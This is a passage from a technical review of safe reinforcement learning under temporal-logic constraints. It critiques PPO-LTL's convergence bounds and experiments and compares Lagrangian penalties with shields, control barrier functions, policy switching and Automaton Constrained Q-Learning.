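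The theorem concerns a simplified algorithm with one multiplier between 0 and a cap $\Lambda$, whereas the published training procedure has a separate, uncapped multiplier for each rule. It bounds two residuals, averaged over all $T$ updates. The policy residual $e_\theta$ is the distance that an exact gradient step would move the policy's parameters, divided by the step size $\kappa$. The multiplier residual is

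$$e_\lambda=\frac1\eta\Big(\min\big\{\Lambda,\,\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta(J_C-d)\}\big\}-\lambda\Big).$$

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is strictly between its floor and its cap, $e_\lambda$ equals the constraint error $J_C-d$. At the cap, $e_\lambda$ is zero for any policy that exceeds the limit $d$, so a residual of zero would not prove that the policy satisfies the constraint.

Let $M$ be the steepest possible gradient of the Lagrangian, $U$ the largest possible constraint error and $W$ the range of the Lagrangian. The gradient estimates have bias of up to $a$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, and the cost estimates have bias of up to $b$ and variance $\sigma_\lambda^2$. The bound for the policy is

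$$\overline{\mathbb E\|e_\theta\|}\le\sqrt{\frac{2(W+2\Lambda U)}{\kappa T}}+O\Big(\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+a^2+\kappa}\Big)+O\Big((M^2+\sigma_\theta^2+a^2)^{1/4}\Big).$$

Only the first term shrinks as training lengthens. The second reflects noise, bias and the step size, so better estimates and smaller steps would reduce it. The third remains even with perfect estimates, because the multiplier keeps changing the objective. The proof allows for a change in cost proportional to $\kappa$ at every step and later divides by $\kappa$, so a smaller step size does not reduce this term.

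The residual of a gradient step is never larger than the gradient itself, so $\|e_\theta\|\le M$ holds trivially. In the proof, the square of the bound's third term is at least $2.83\,\Lambda M_C M$, where $M_C$ is the largest gradient norm of the cost. The theorem's bound can therefore be tighter than the trivial one only if $M$ exceeds $2.83\,\Lambda M_C$.

The bound for the multiplier is

$$\overline{\mathbb E|e_\lambda|}\le\sqrt{\frac{W}{\eta T}}+O\Big(\sqrt{U^2+\sigma_\lambda^2+b^2+\kappa^2+\tfrac{M^2}{\eta}}\Big)+O\Big(\tfrac{\kappa}{\sqrt\eta}\sqrt{M^2+\sigma_\theta^2+a^2}\Big).$$

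The first term again disappears with long training, and the third can be small if $\kappa$ is small. The middle term contains $U$, the largest constraint error any policy can have. The bound $|e_\lambda|\le U$ holds even without the theorem, because the floor and the cap can only shorten the multiplier's step. Whether the theorem adds anything depends on the constants hidden in the $O$ notation.

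The steps of the proof supply them. With unlimited training, no noise or bias and a vanishing policy step, the bound on the average of $e_\lambda^2$ is

$$\tfrac34U^2+\frac{M^2}{2\eta}.$$

This is below $U^2$ only if $\eta>2M^2/U^2$. For $\eta=0.02$, the highest multiplier rate in the reported sensitivity tests, the steepest gradient $M$ would have to be less than a tenth of $U$. Even a very large $\eta$ would only lower the bound to $0.87\,U$. If violation rates can range from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.1, then $U=0.9$ and the bound on the excess is 0.78, which would allow a policy that breaks the rule in 88% of runs. A large $\eta$ also makes $e_\lambda$ small whatever the policy does, because the multiplier cannot move further than $\Lambda$ and so $|e_\lambda|\le\Lambda/\eta$.

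In the stop-sign car example, the reward has a slope of 5 and the cost a slope of 1, so the cap $\Lambda$ must be at least 5 for the penalty to offset the reward. For every such cap and every pair of learning rates, neither bound improves on the trivial ones.

Some constant term is unavoidable with fixed learning rates, since the car's oscillation never dies out. A guarantee that improves with longer training therefore needs learning rates that depend on the training length. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) also has a separate term for the multiplier's step size in its bound, but makes the step size smaller as the planned training time $T$ grows. The bounds on the reward shortfall and the violation then both fall to zero as $T^{-1/5}$. This is slow, since reducing them tenfold takes 100,000 times as much training.

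PPO-LTL may work well in practice, but its theorem provides no evidence that it does. The theorem's assumptions involve the logic only by including the automaton state in the input, so the same bounds would apply to any other cost.

### Temporal rules that no sample size can cover

For some temporal-logic formulas, no learning algorithm, with or without a Lagrange multiplier, can guarantee that its policy will probably be close to the best after a finite number of steps in an unknown environment. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this guarantee is possible only for formulas that can always be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps.

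The explanation uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state $g$ and has two actions. One action leads to a good state $h$ with a small probability $p$, the other leads to a bad state $q$ with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The environments differ only in which action can lead to $h$. Under the rule $F\,h$, "eventually reach $h$", always choosing that action succeeds with probability 1, and always choosing the other never succeeds.

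The agent can tell the environments apart only after it has left $g$. If $p$ is one in a million, it has about a 1% chance of leaving within 10,000 steps. Otherwise it can only guess which environment it is in. More steps would solve the problem for this $p$, but for any fixed number of steps, a small enough $p$ makes the agent unlikely to leave $g$.

The rule $G\,\neg q$, "never reach $q$", has the same problem, so even simple safety rules are unlearnable in this sense over an infinite future. Constraints do not avoid the problem. If the rule must hold with probability at least 0.9, no single policy can achieve this in both environments, because a policy that succeeds with probability $x$ in one succeeds with probability $1-x$ in the other.

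A deadline removes the obstacle. If the agent must reach $h$ within 1,000 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the good action succeeds in only 0.1% of runs, so choosing the wrong action lowers the satisfaction probability by at most 0.001. Transitions too rare to appear in the data have little effect before the deadline. The limit therefore does not apply to STL formulas with bounded operators, or to LTL rules that the designer judges at the end of a fixed-length episode.

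Yang and colleagues describe other workarounds, each of which changes the problem. One is to assume more about the environment. If the designer knows that $p$ is at least 0.001, about 4,600 steps give a 99% chance of seeing the agent leave $g$. Another is to replace the satisfaction probability with a discounted measure, which matches the original rule only in a limit that training never reaches. A third is to report a confidence interval for the satisfaction probability, but in the worst case that interval runs from 0 to 1.

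Kalagarla and colleagues' tabular method for STL is on the learnable side of this boundary. Its episodes have a fixed number of steps, and its flag for the whole formula turns the constraint into an expected cost at the last step, which tabular proofs can handle. The same reduction works for finite-trace LTL, which defines truth for runs that end, if the episodes have a fixed maximum length. The remaining difficulty for these rules is the size of the table.

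### Premises that fail for deep networks

The proofs above rely on conditions that training with deep networks usually breaks:

- **An accurate critic.** Tessler and colleagues' proof has the critic converge to the true values before the policy changes noticeably, and Lu and colleagues' main results assume exact values. Network critics have persistent errors.
- **The best policy for each multiplier.** The mixture guarantees of Buckley and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues require it. A network may find only a local optimum, or may never produce a run that satisfies the rule.
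- **Separate and shrinking step sizes.** Common implementations keep their learning rates fixed, and the Adam optimiser rescales every step, so the multiplier may not be the slowest part of the system.
- **Parameters in a bounded, convex set.** Zhang and colleagues assume this for PPO. Clipping discourages large changes within one batch, but it does not confine the network's weights to any fixed region.
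- **Policies that are simple functions of fixed features.** Lu and colleagues' extension to large state spaces depends on log-linear policies. A deep network learns its features during training, so the conditions on their quality have no fixed object to apply to.

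## Tests in navigation and driving, and comparison with enforced safety

The convergence proofs for PPO-LTL do not cover training with deep networks, so the case for it depends on experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained it in two simulators, with three random seeds per method. Their tables support a weaker claim than their conclusion that PPO-LTL consistently reduces violations and keeps performance competitive.

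### A robot among coloured zones

In ZonesEnv, a small robot moves between coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until you reach green". Hitting a wall lowers its reward, and breaking a temporal rule adds to its cost. Each agent trained for 200,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian has a multiplier but no memory for the temporal rules. PPO-Mask replaces an action about to cause harm with a fixed fallback, and PPO-Shielding blocks actions it predicts to be unsafe. The two versions of PPO-LTL, A and B, have cost limits of 0.05 and 0.07.

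| Method | Reward | Wall-hit rate | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | none |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 0.0018 |

Plain PPO hit walls least often, though its lead over PPO-LTL is well within the spread between seeds. PPO-LTL earned more reward than the two methods that intervene in single actions. The table doesn't include any measure of how often the agents broke the temporal rules. The text gives a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but no matching figure for PPO or PPO-LTL, so these results don't show whether PPO-LTL followed the rules better.

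The final multipliers are also tiny. At $\lambda=0.0048$, even a cost of 57 would reduce an objective of roughly 18 by only about 0.27. A multiplier this close to zero is normal when a policy stays within its limit without a penalty, but the constraint then has little influence on the policy. PPO-Lagrangian earned 29% more reward than plain PPO, even though its multiplier ended at zero, which makes their final objectives the same. Something other than the final multiplier must explain the difference.

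Tightening the limit did not consistently reduce wall collisions. The collision rates were 6.7%, 4.3%, 4.7% and 5.7% with limits of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, respectively. The multiplier's learning rate also increased with the limit, so these runs do not separate the effects of the two.

### Driving in CARLA

In CARLA, each agent learned to drive in a simulated town for 100,000 steps. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two further safe-learning baselines.

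| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Length (steps) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 4,030 | 8 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 | 9,460 | 7 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 0.027 ± 0.011 | 926 | 57 |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 | 1,338 | 38 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 | 93 | 164 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 6,616 | 103 |
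| PPO-LTL-A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 703 | 154 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 4,859 | 10 |

PPO-LTL-A's collision rate is 45% lower than plain PPO's. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. PPO-LTL-B's route completion is a stronger result, at 24% against 1% for plain PPO, and it varied little across seeds.

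The collision rates are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define a violation rate as the number of events divided by the number of steps, but by that definition plain PPO's 8 collisions in 4,030 steps would give a rate of 0.002, and PPO-Shielding's 164 collisions in 93 steps would give one above 1. PPO-LTL-A had 154 collisions, almost as many as PPO-Shielding, whose driving they call reckless.

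The experiments also varied the cost limit. PPO-LTL-A used a limit of 0.02 and PPO-LTL-B used 0.1, but these runs may also differ from the others in other settings.

| Limit | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Reported cost | Final $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.229 | 0.033 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.020 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.236 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
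| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Neither safety nor progress changes steadily with the limit, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Whether PPO-LTL-A met its limit depends on the limit's unit, which is unclear. If the limit is a total per episode, like the reported cost, PPO-LTL-A's cost was more than twelve times its limit, while PPO-LTL-B met its own. If it is an average per step, PPO-LTL-A was far below it, because a total cost of 0.25 over 703 steps averages about 0.0004 per step. The final multiplier of 0.71 suggests that at least some agents exceeded their limit for a while.

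The reported cost does not track collisions either. The loosest limit had the lowest cost in this table but the highest collision rate. Four other variants, whose only rule was to avoid collisions, had costs between 0.00 and 0.01 but collision rates from 0.19 to 0.35. Collisions must carry very little weight in this cost, or the two columns must use different scales.

One of these collision-only variants completed 26.9% of its route on average, more than PPO-LTL-B, with a collision rate of 0.193. Its spread was 29.7 points, so a single good seed may account for the average. Removing the collision rule from PPO-LTL left the collision rate at 0.159, close to PPO-LTL-A's 0.143, although that car completed under 1% of its route. It is therefore doubtful that the collision rule reduced collisions. Several constraint types, such as leaving the road or speeding, depend only on the car's present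 state, so these tests make little use of the automaton's memory.

The training was also short, at 100,000 steps, enough for about 20 episodes as long as PPO-LTL-B's. Spoor and colleagues trained each of their simulated robots for 35 million steps.

### Learning the constants of an STL rule

PPO-LTL needs a complete rule. Sometimes the designer knows its form but not its numbers, for example that a robot must not go too fast, but not how fast is too fast. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an STL template with blanks, ten runs that an expert has labelled safe and ten labelled unsafe. Their method then alternates between two searches:

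1. An outer search looks for constants $p$ that separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. It minimises the average of two error rates, the share of safe runs that break the rule and the share of unsafe runs that satisfy it. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which models how the error depends on the constants and tries the values with the largest expected improvement.
2. An inner search trains a policy under the resulting rule, using TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier. Each step that breaks the rule costs 1, and the limit is $d=0$.
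3. The policy makes 50 new runs, which the expert labels. If enough of them are safe, the method stops. Otherwise it adds them to the data and returns to the first step.

The new runs are informative because a reward-seeking policy exploits any gap in the learned rule. If the learned speed limit is too high, the agent will tend to drive at speeds between the true limit and the learned one. The expert will label those runs unsafe, and the next search can then lower the limit.

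Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three tasks: circling between two boundaries, reaching goals among eight hazards, and running under a speed limit. A program with access to the true rule supplied the labels, so the tests did not include human error. The method took an average of 9, 17 and 6 rounds, respectively, using 300 to 850 new labels. Each cell below gives the reward and the number of violations per episode, averaged over three seeds.

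| Task | No constraint | True constants | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.41 | 57.0 / 8.39 |
| Goal | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
| Speed limit | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.67 | 2,115 / 0.62 |

None of these averages is zero, although the text reports zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks. Learning the constants removed most violations in the circle and speed tasks, and about half in the goal task. Even agents trained with the true constants exceeded the limit of zero, so some of the violations come from the policy training. The multiplier's learning rate may contribute, because at 0.0000005 with Adam, a million updates can raise $\lambda$ by only about 0.5.

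In the circle task, the true boundaries are at $-1.20$ and $1.0$, and the learned ones are at $-0.93$ and $1.064$. The learned rule is too strict on the left and slightly too loose on the right, where an agent can break the true rule without being penalised. The learned speed limit is 4% too high, but it classified every labelled run correctly because none of them fell between the true and learned limits. The goal task has 16 unknown coordinates, and the centre of one learned hazard is 0.6 from its true position. Since the hazards have a radius of 0.4, the learned circle covers only about 14% of the real one. The rule still misclassified only 5% of the labelled runs, so a low error rate on these runs does not mean that every hazard was located accurately.

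The method stops when 90% of runs are safe, or 75% in the goal task. Yifru and Baheri state that it does not guarantee a safe policy. The method learns positions and speeds but not deadlines.

### Shields

A limit on expected cost lets the agent make mistakes and then penalises them, whereas a shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two arrangements. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe.

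A program builds a shield by combining an automaton for the safety rule with an abstract model of the environment and treating the result as a game between the agent and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that never violates the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield allows the actions that keep the agent in safe states.

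This makes the shield act before a violation is near. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 3 cells per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 before each move. It needs 3 cells to stop, since it moves 2, then 1, then 0. With 5 cells left, the car can still stop in time, but keeping its speed for one more step would leave it only 2 cells, so the shield makes it brake. Once the automaton has recorded the stop, the shield lets the car enter the junction.

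The guarantee holds from the first training step, provided the model includes everything that can happen in the environment. Building that model used to require expertise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates it for small grid worlds. One function call writes a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such models. A second program computes the shield once, before training. On a slippery cliff, the shield uses the lowest probability of falling into lava that the agent can achieve after each action. Supporters of shielding argue that it lets the agent concentrate on the task instead of learning by trial and error what to avoid.

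When slips can happen, the designer has to choose how much risk a shield allows per action, and small risks can accumulate. If the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, an agent that takes 100 such actions can have a 63% chance of failing.

Most shields also have fixed rules. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built one that changes its rules while the agent runs, described in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the agent will meet its obligations". When the environment breaks an assumption, the shield repairs the formula, and weakens the agent's goals only if it has to. They report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance in a mine-pump problem and the Atari game Seaquest, though perfect compliance means less when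 the shield may relax the goals. Fixed controllers often earned far less reward than they could have.

### Control barrier functions

Shields based on games need a finite model. For continuous motion, engineers use a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter makes the smallest change to the agent's action that ensures

$$\dot h(s)+\alpha h(s)\ge 0.$$

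The maximum rate at which the safety margin can shrink is then proportional to the remaining margin. If $h$ is a car's distance to a wall and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away.

*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) derives the barriers from the automaton. In each automaton state, the program finds the events that would permanently violate the rule and adds barriers to prevent them. For example, if the robot must visit region $c$ before $a$ or $b$, barriers surround $a$ and $b$ until it has visited $c$.

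The filter needs a model of how the robot moves in response to commands. In a test with a wheeled robot that had to stay inside a channel, agents with the filter never left the channel during training. Agents without it left the channel at first, but less often as they learned. All versions ended with similar returns. The filter had no model of how the two moving obstacles moved, so it could not protect the robot from them, and the agent had to learn to avoid them from its reward. A filter can also trap a robot. When a simple controller steered towards a goal outside the channel, the filter stopped the robot at the edge and it stayed there. The learned policy turned towards another goal instead.

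*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), extends barriers to STL rules with deadlines and moving targets. "Dynamic" refers to the targets, as the formula stays the same. The barrier measures spare time. For a single target it is

$$b=\text{time left}-\frac{\text{distance}+\text{target's top speed}\times\text{time left}}{\text{agent's top speed}-\text{largest disturbance}}.$$

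Suppose a robot has 60 steps to reach a charging station that is 30 metres away and can move 0.2 metres per step. The robot moves at most 1 metre per step, and disturbances can shorten each step by up to 0.1 metres. In the worst case it must travel 42 metres, which takes 47 steps, so it has 13 spare steps to collect reward. As $b$ nears zero, the filter steers the robot to the charger. With several targets, the barrier also leaves time for the later journeys.

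The method assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the designer knows all the speed bounds. When the robot cannot act strongly enough to meet the barrier condition, the filter relaxes it by an amount $\epsilon$. Yüksel and colleagues proved that the resulting delay is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, but their theorem does not bound $\epsilon$ in advance.

In one test, SAC agents had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and they met the rule in 99.56% of cases during training. A second test added timed visits to two randomly moving targets, and the rate fell to 95.2%. Most failures were late arrivals. Both agents earned less reward than an agent without the rule, because they had to leave the high-reward area. A failure rate of 4.8% would only just satisfy an ordinary probability limit of $d=0.05$. The filter, however, kept the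 average failure rate this low over all of training, including the early episodes.

### A probability bound in every episode

Some methods accept a known failure rate but enforce it from the first episode. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which moves are possible and which succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the number of successful moves needed to satisfy the rule and $k$ the number of steps left. If a failed move sets the agent back by at most one, it can afford $(k-D)/2$ failures, rounded down. Its chance of success is therefore at least

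$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (k-D)/2\rfloor}\binom{k}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{k-i}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $D=6$ and $k=10$, the bound is 0.93. The method removes every action that could lower the bound below the required probability. If no action remains, the agent heads straight for its target.

A drone on an 8-by-8 grid had to make timed deliveries with probability at least 0.7 while collecting reward elsewhere. It completed the deliveries on time in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. An agent that learned only the delivery task, using rewards, succeeded in 35.8% because it failed so often early in training.

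The theorem guarantees the required probability in every episode, but its proof overlooks how the robot's behaviour depends on the outcomes of its earlier moves. Suppose a robot stands at the end of a corridor, six moves from its goal, with eight steps left and a required probability of 0.8. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot back one cell, if there is one. The bound is 0.813, so the theorem applies. If the first five moves succeed, the robot has three steps left for its last move, and the method lets it spend two of them waiting to collect reward. It then has only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The method lets the robot take new risks after good luck but doesn't compensate for bad luck. If the robot always waits when allowed, its overall success probability is 0.78, below the required 0.8. This problem didn't show in the drone test because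 the bound was conservative enough.

Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, avoid it by deciding before each episode. With probability $w$ the agent follows a fixed policy that heads for satisfaction, and otherwise it follows a policy that learns only to maximise reward. If the fixed policy succeeds with probability $P$, the episode satisfies the rule with probability at least $wP$. The method sets

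$$w=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\text{required probability}}{\text{lower confidence bound on }P}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the fixed policy succeeded in 95 of its first 100 episodes. At 99% confidence, the lower bound on $P$ is 0.86, so a requirement of 0.7 gives $w=0.81$. The agent is then free to pursue reward in 19% of episodes. With more data, the bound approaches 0.95 and this share rises to about 26%.

The designer has to know as much about the transitions as in the earlier method, and must check in advance that the fixed policy is good enough. The guarantee then holds in each episode "with high confidence", because the true $P$ could be below the estimated bound. The guaranteed probability also accounts for the random choice of policy, so once the agent has chosen the reward-seeking policy, the chance of satisfying the rule in that episode may be zero.

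Switching between policies is the same kind of mixture as in the two-route problem, but without a multiplier. In tests of 1,000 episodes on the 8-by-8 grid, the switching agents earned more than agents with some actions removed, partly because their reward policy had a much smaller state space to learn. Rewards fell for both methods as the required probability rose. With longer training, a single policy that combines both aims can sometimes do better than switching, for example by passing through a high-reward area on the way to a delivery.

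### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also filters actions, but it learns the filter from experience and needs no model of the environment. The designer supplies the formula, a function that measures the safety margin of each event, and the location of each subgoal. One critic, $Q_R$, estimates future reward, and another, $Q_S$, estimates the smallest future safety margin. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_R$ among those with $Q_S>0$, so it needs no multiplier or tuned limit.

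The safety critic learns from the target

$$y=\gamma_S\,\min\{m,\;Q_S(s',a')\}+(1-\gamma_S)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the present margin and $\gamma_S$ rises towards 1 during training. If the present margin is 0.5 and the critic expects a smallest margin of $-0.2$ later, the target approaches $-0.2$, and the filter blocks the action. The margin depends on the automaton state, so a region can be forbidden at one stage of a task and allowed at the next. The reward critic learns faster through hindsight replay, which relabels a failed run as a success at reaching the place where it ended up.

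Manganaris and colleagues proved that both critics converge for finite problems, given unlimited training and suitable step sizes. Nothing prevents violations before convergence, and the agent needs some violations to learn the filter. The researchers conclude that the final policy never breaks the rule if such a policy exists. This holds in deterministic environments but can fail in noisy ones, because the constraint applies to the *expected* smallest margin. As with expected robustness, wide margins in most runs can offset failures in the rest.

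The tests covered three simulated robots and five tasks, with five seeds and 5 million steps each. On the three tasks with safety rules, the method succeeded in 60% to 100% of test runs, while two earlier methods for LTL tasks never exceeded 15%. The 60% result, for a simple moving point, has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is exactly what would result if three of the five trained policies always succeeded and two always failed. A policy for a robot arm succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on a real arm in a storage cabinet whose dimensions matched the simulation.

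Replacing the smallest margin with a discounted sum of costs lowered the success rate on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. This is evidence against using summed costs to filter individual actions. The comparison does not test Lagrangian methods, because the modified agent still had a filter and no multiplier. Reaching the goals was the agents' only source of reward, so the experiments cannot show how much filtering would reduce a separate reward.

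### The case for soft limits and the case for enforcement

| Method | Needed beforehand | What it guarantees, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | A cost signal and a limit | An average, after training, if training converges |
| Shield | A model of everything the environment can do | No violation of the safety rule, from the first step |
| Barrier function | The agent's dynamics and bounds on disturbances | Safety from the first step, or a delay that depends on $\epsilon$ |
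| Policy switching | The possible transitions and the likely ones | A minimum probability in each episode, with high confidence |
| Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Safety margins and subgoals | A positive expected margin, in the limit of training |

The main argument for soft limits is that they need little prior knowledge. Manganaris and colleagues point out that shields typically rely on known dynamics or a discrete model of the environment, which a designer may not have. If the model is wrong, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. PPO-Shielding had the highest wall-hit rate in ZonesEnv, 12%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to trouble with continuous motion. A shield with a correct model of the walls would have prevented every hit, so the result reflects a poor model more than a limit of shielding itself.

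Zhang and colleagues also argue that blocking actions restricts exploration and changes the distribution of data the agent learns from, whereas cost signals give the agent feedback and make it easy to add rules. But soft limits can also reduce reward. With the true speed limit, Yifru and Baheri's running robot earned 74% less reward than without a constraint. Most of that loss comes from the speed limit itself, so it would occur with any method that enforced the limit.

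Advocates of enforcement object to the failures that penalty methods allow during training. Aksaray and colleagues note that penalties do not guarantee safety early on, before the agent has learned from them. Yüksel and colleagues object partly on practical grounds, because a real robot that crashes or runs out of power stops learning until a person intervenes. These failures have almost no consequences in a simulator, so many Lagrangian methods can ignore them.

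The objection also applies after training if even one violation is unacceptable. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 10 runs a day can meet a limit of $d=0.01$ and still break the rule 100 times a day. Lowering the limit reduces this number, but it also leaves fewer violations to learn from and makes their rate harder to measure. Policy switching does not resolve the objection either, because it deliberately breaks the rule as often as the limit allows.

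Adding a filter only after training is a poor compromise. Li and Belta used the barriers in every final test, and agents that had trained without them succeeded less often, because some had learned to leave the channel to get around obstacles and became stuck at its edge. In their full system, the barriers keep the robot in the channel during training, which requires knowing only the robot's own dynamics, and the robot learns from the reward to avoid the moving obstacles, for which there is no model.
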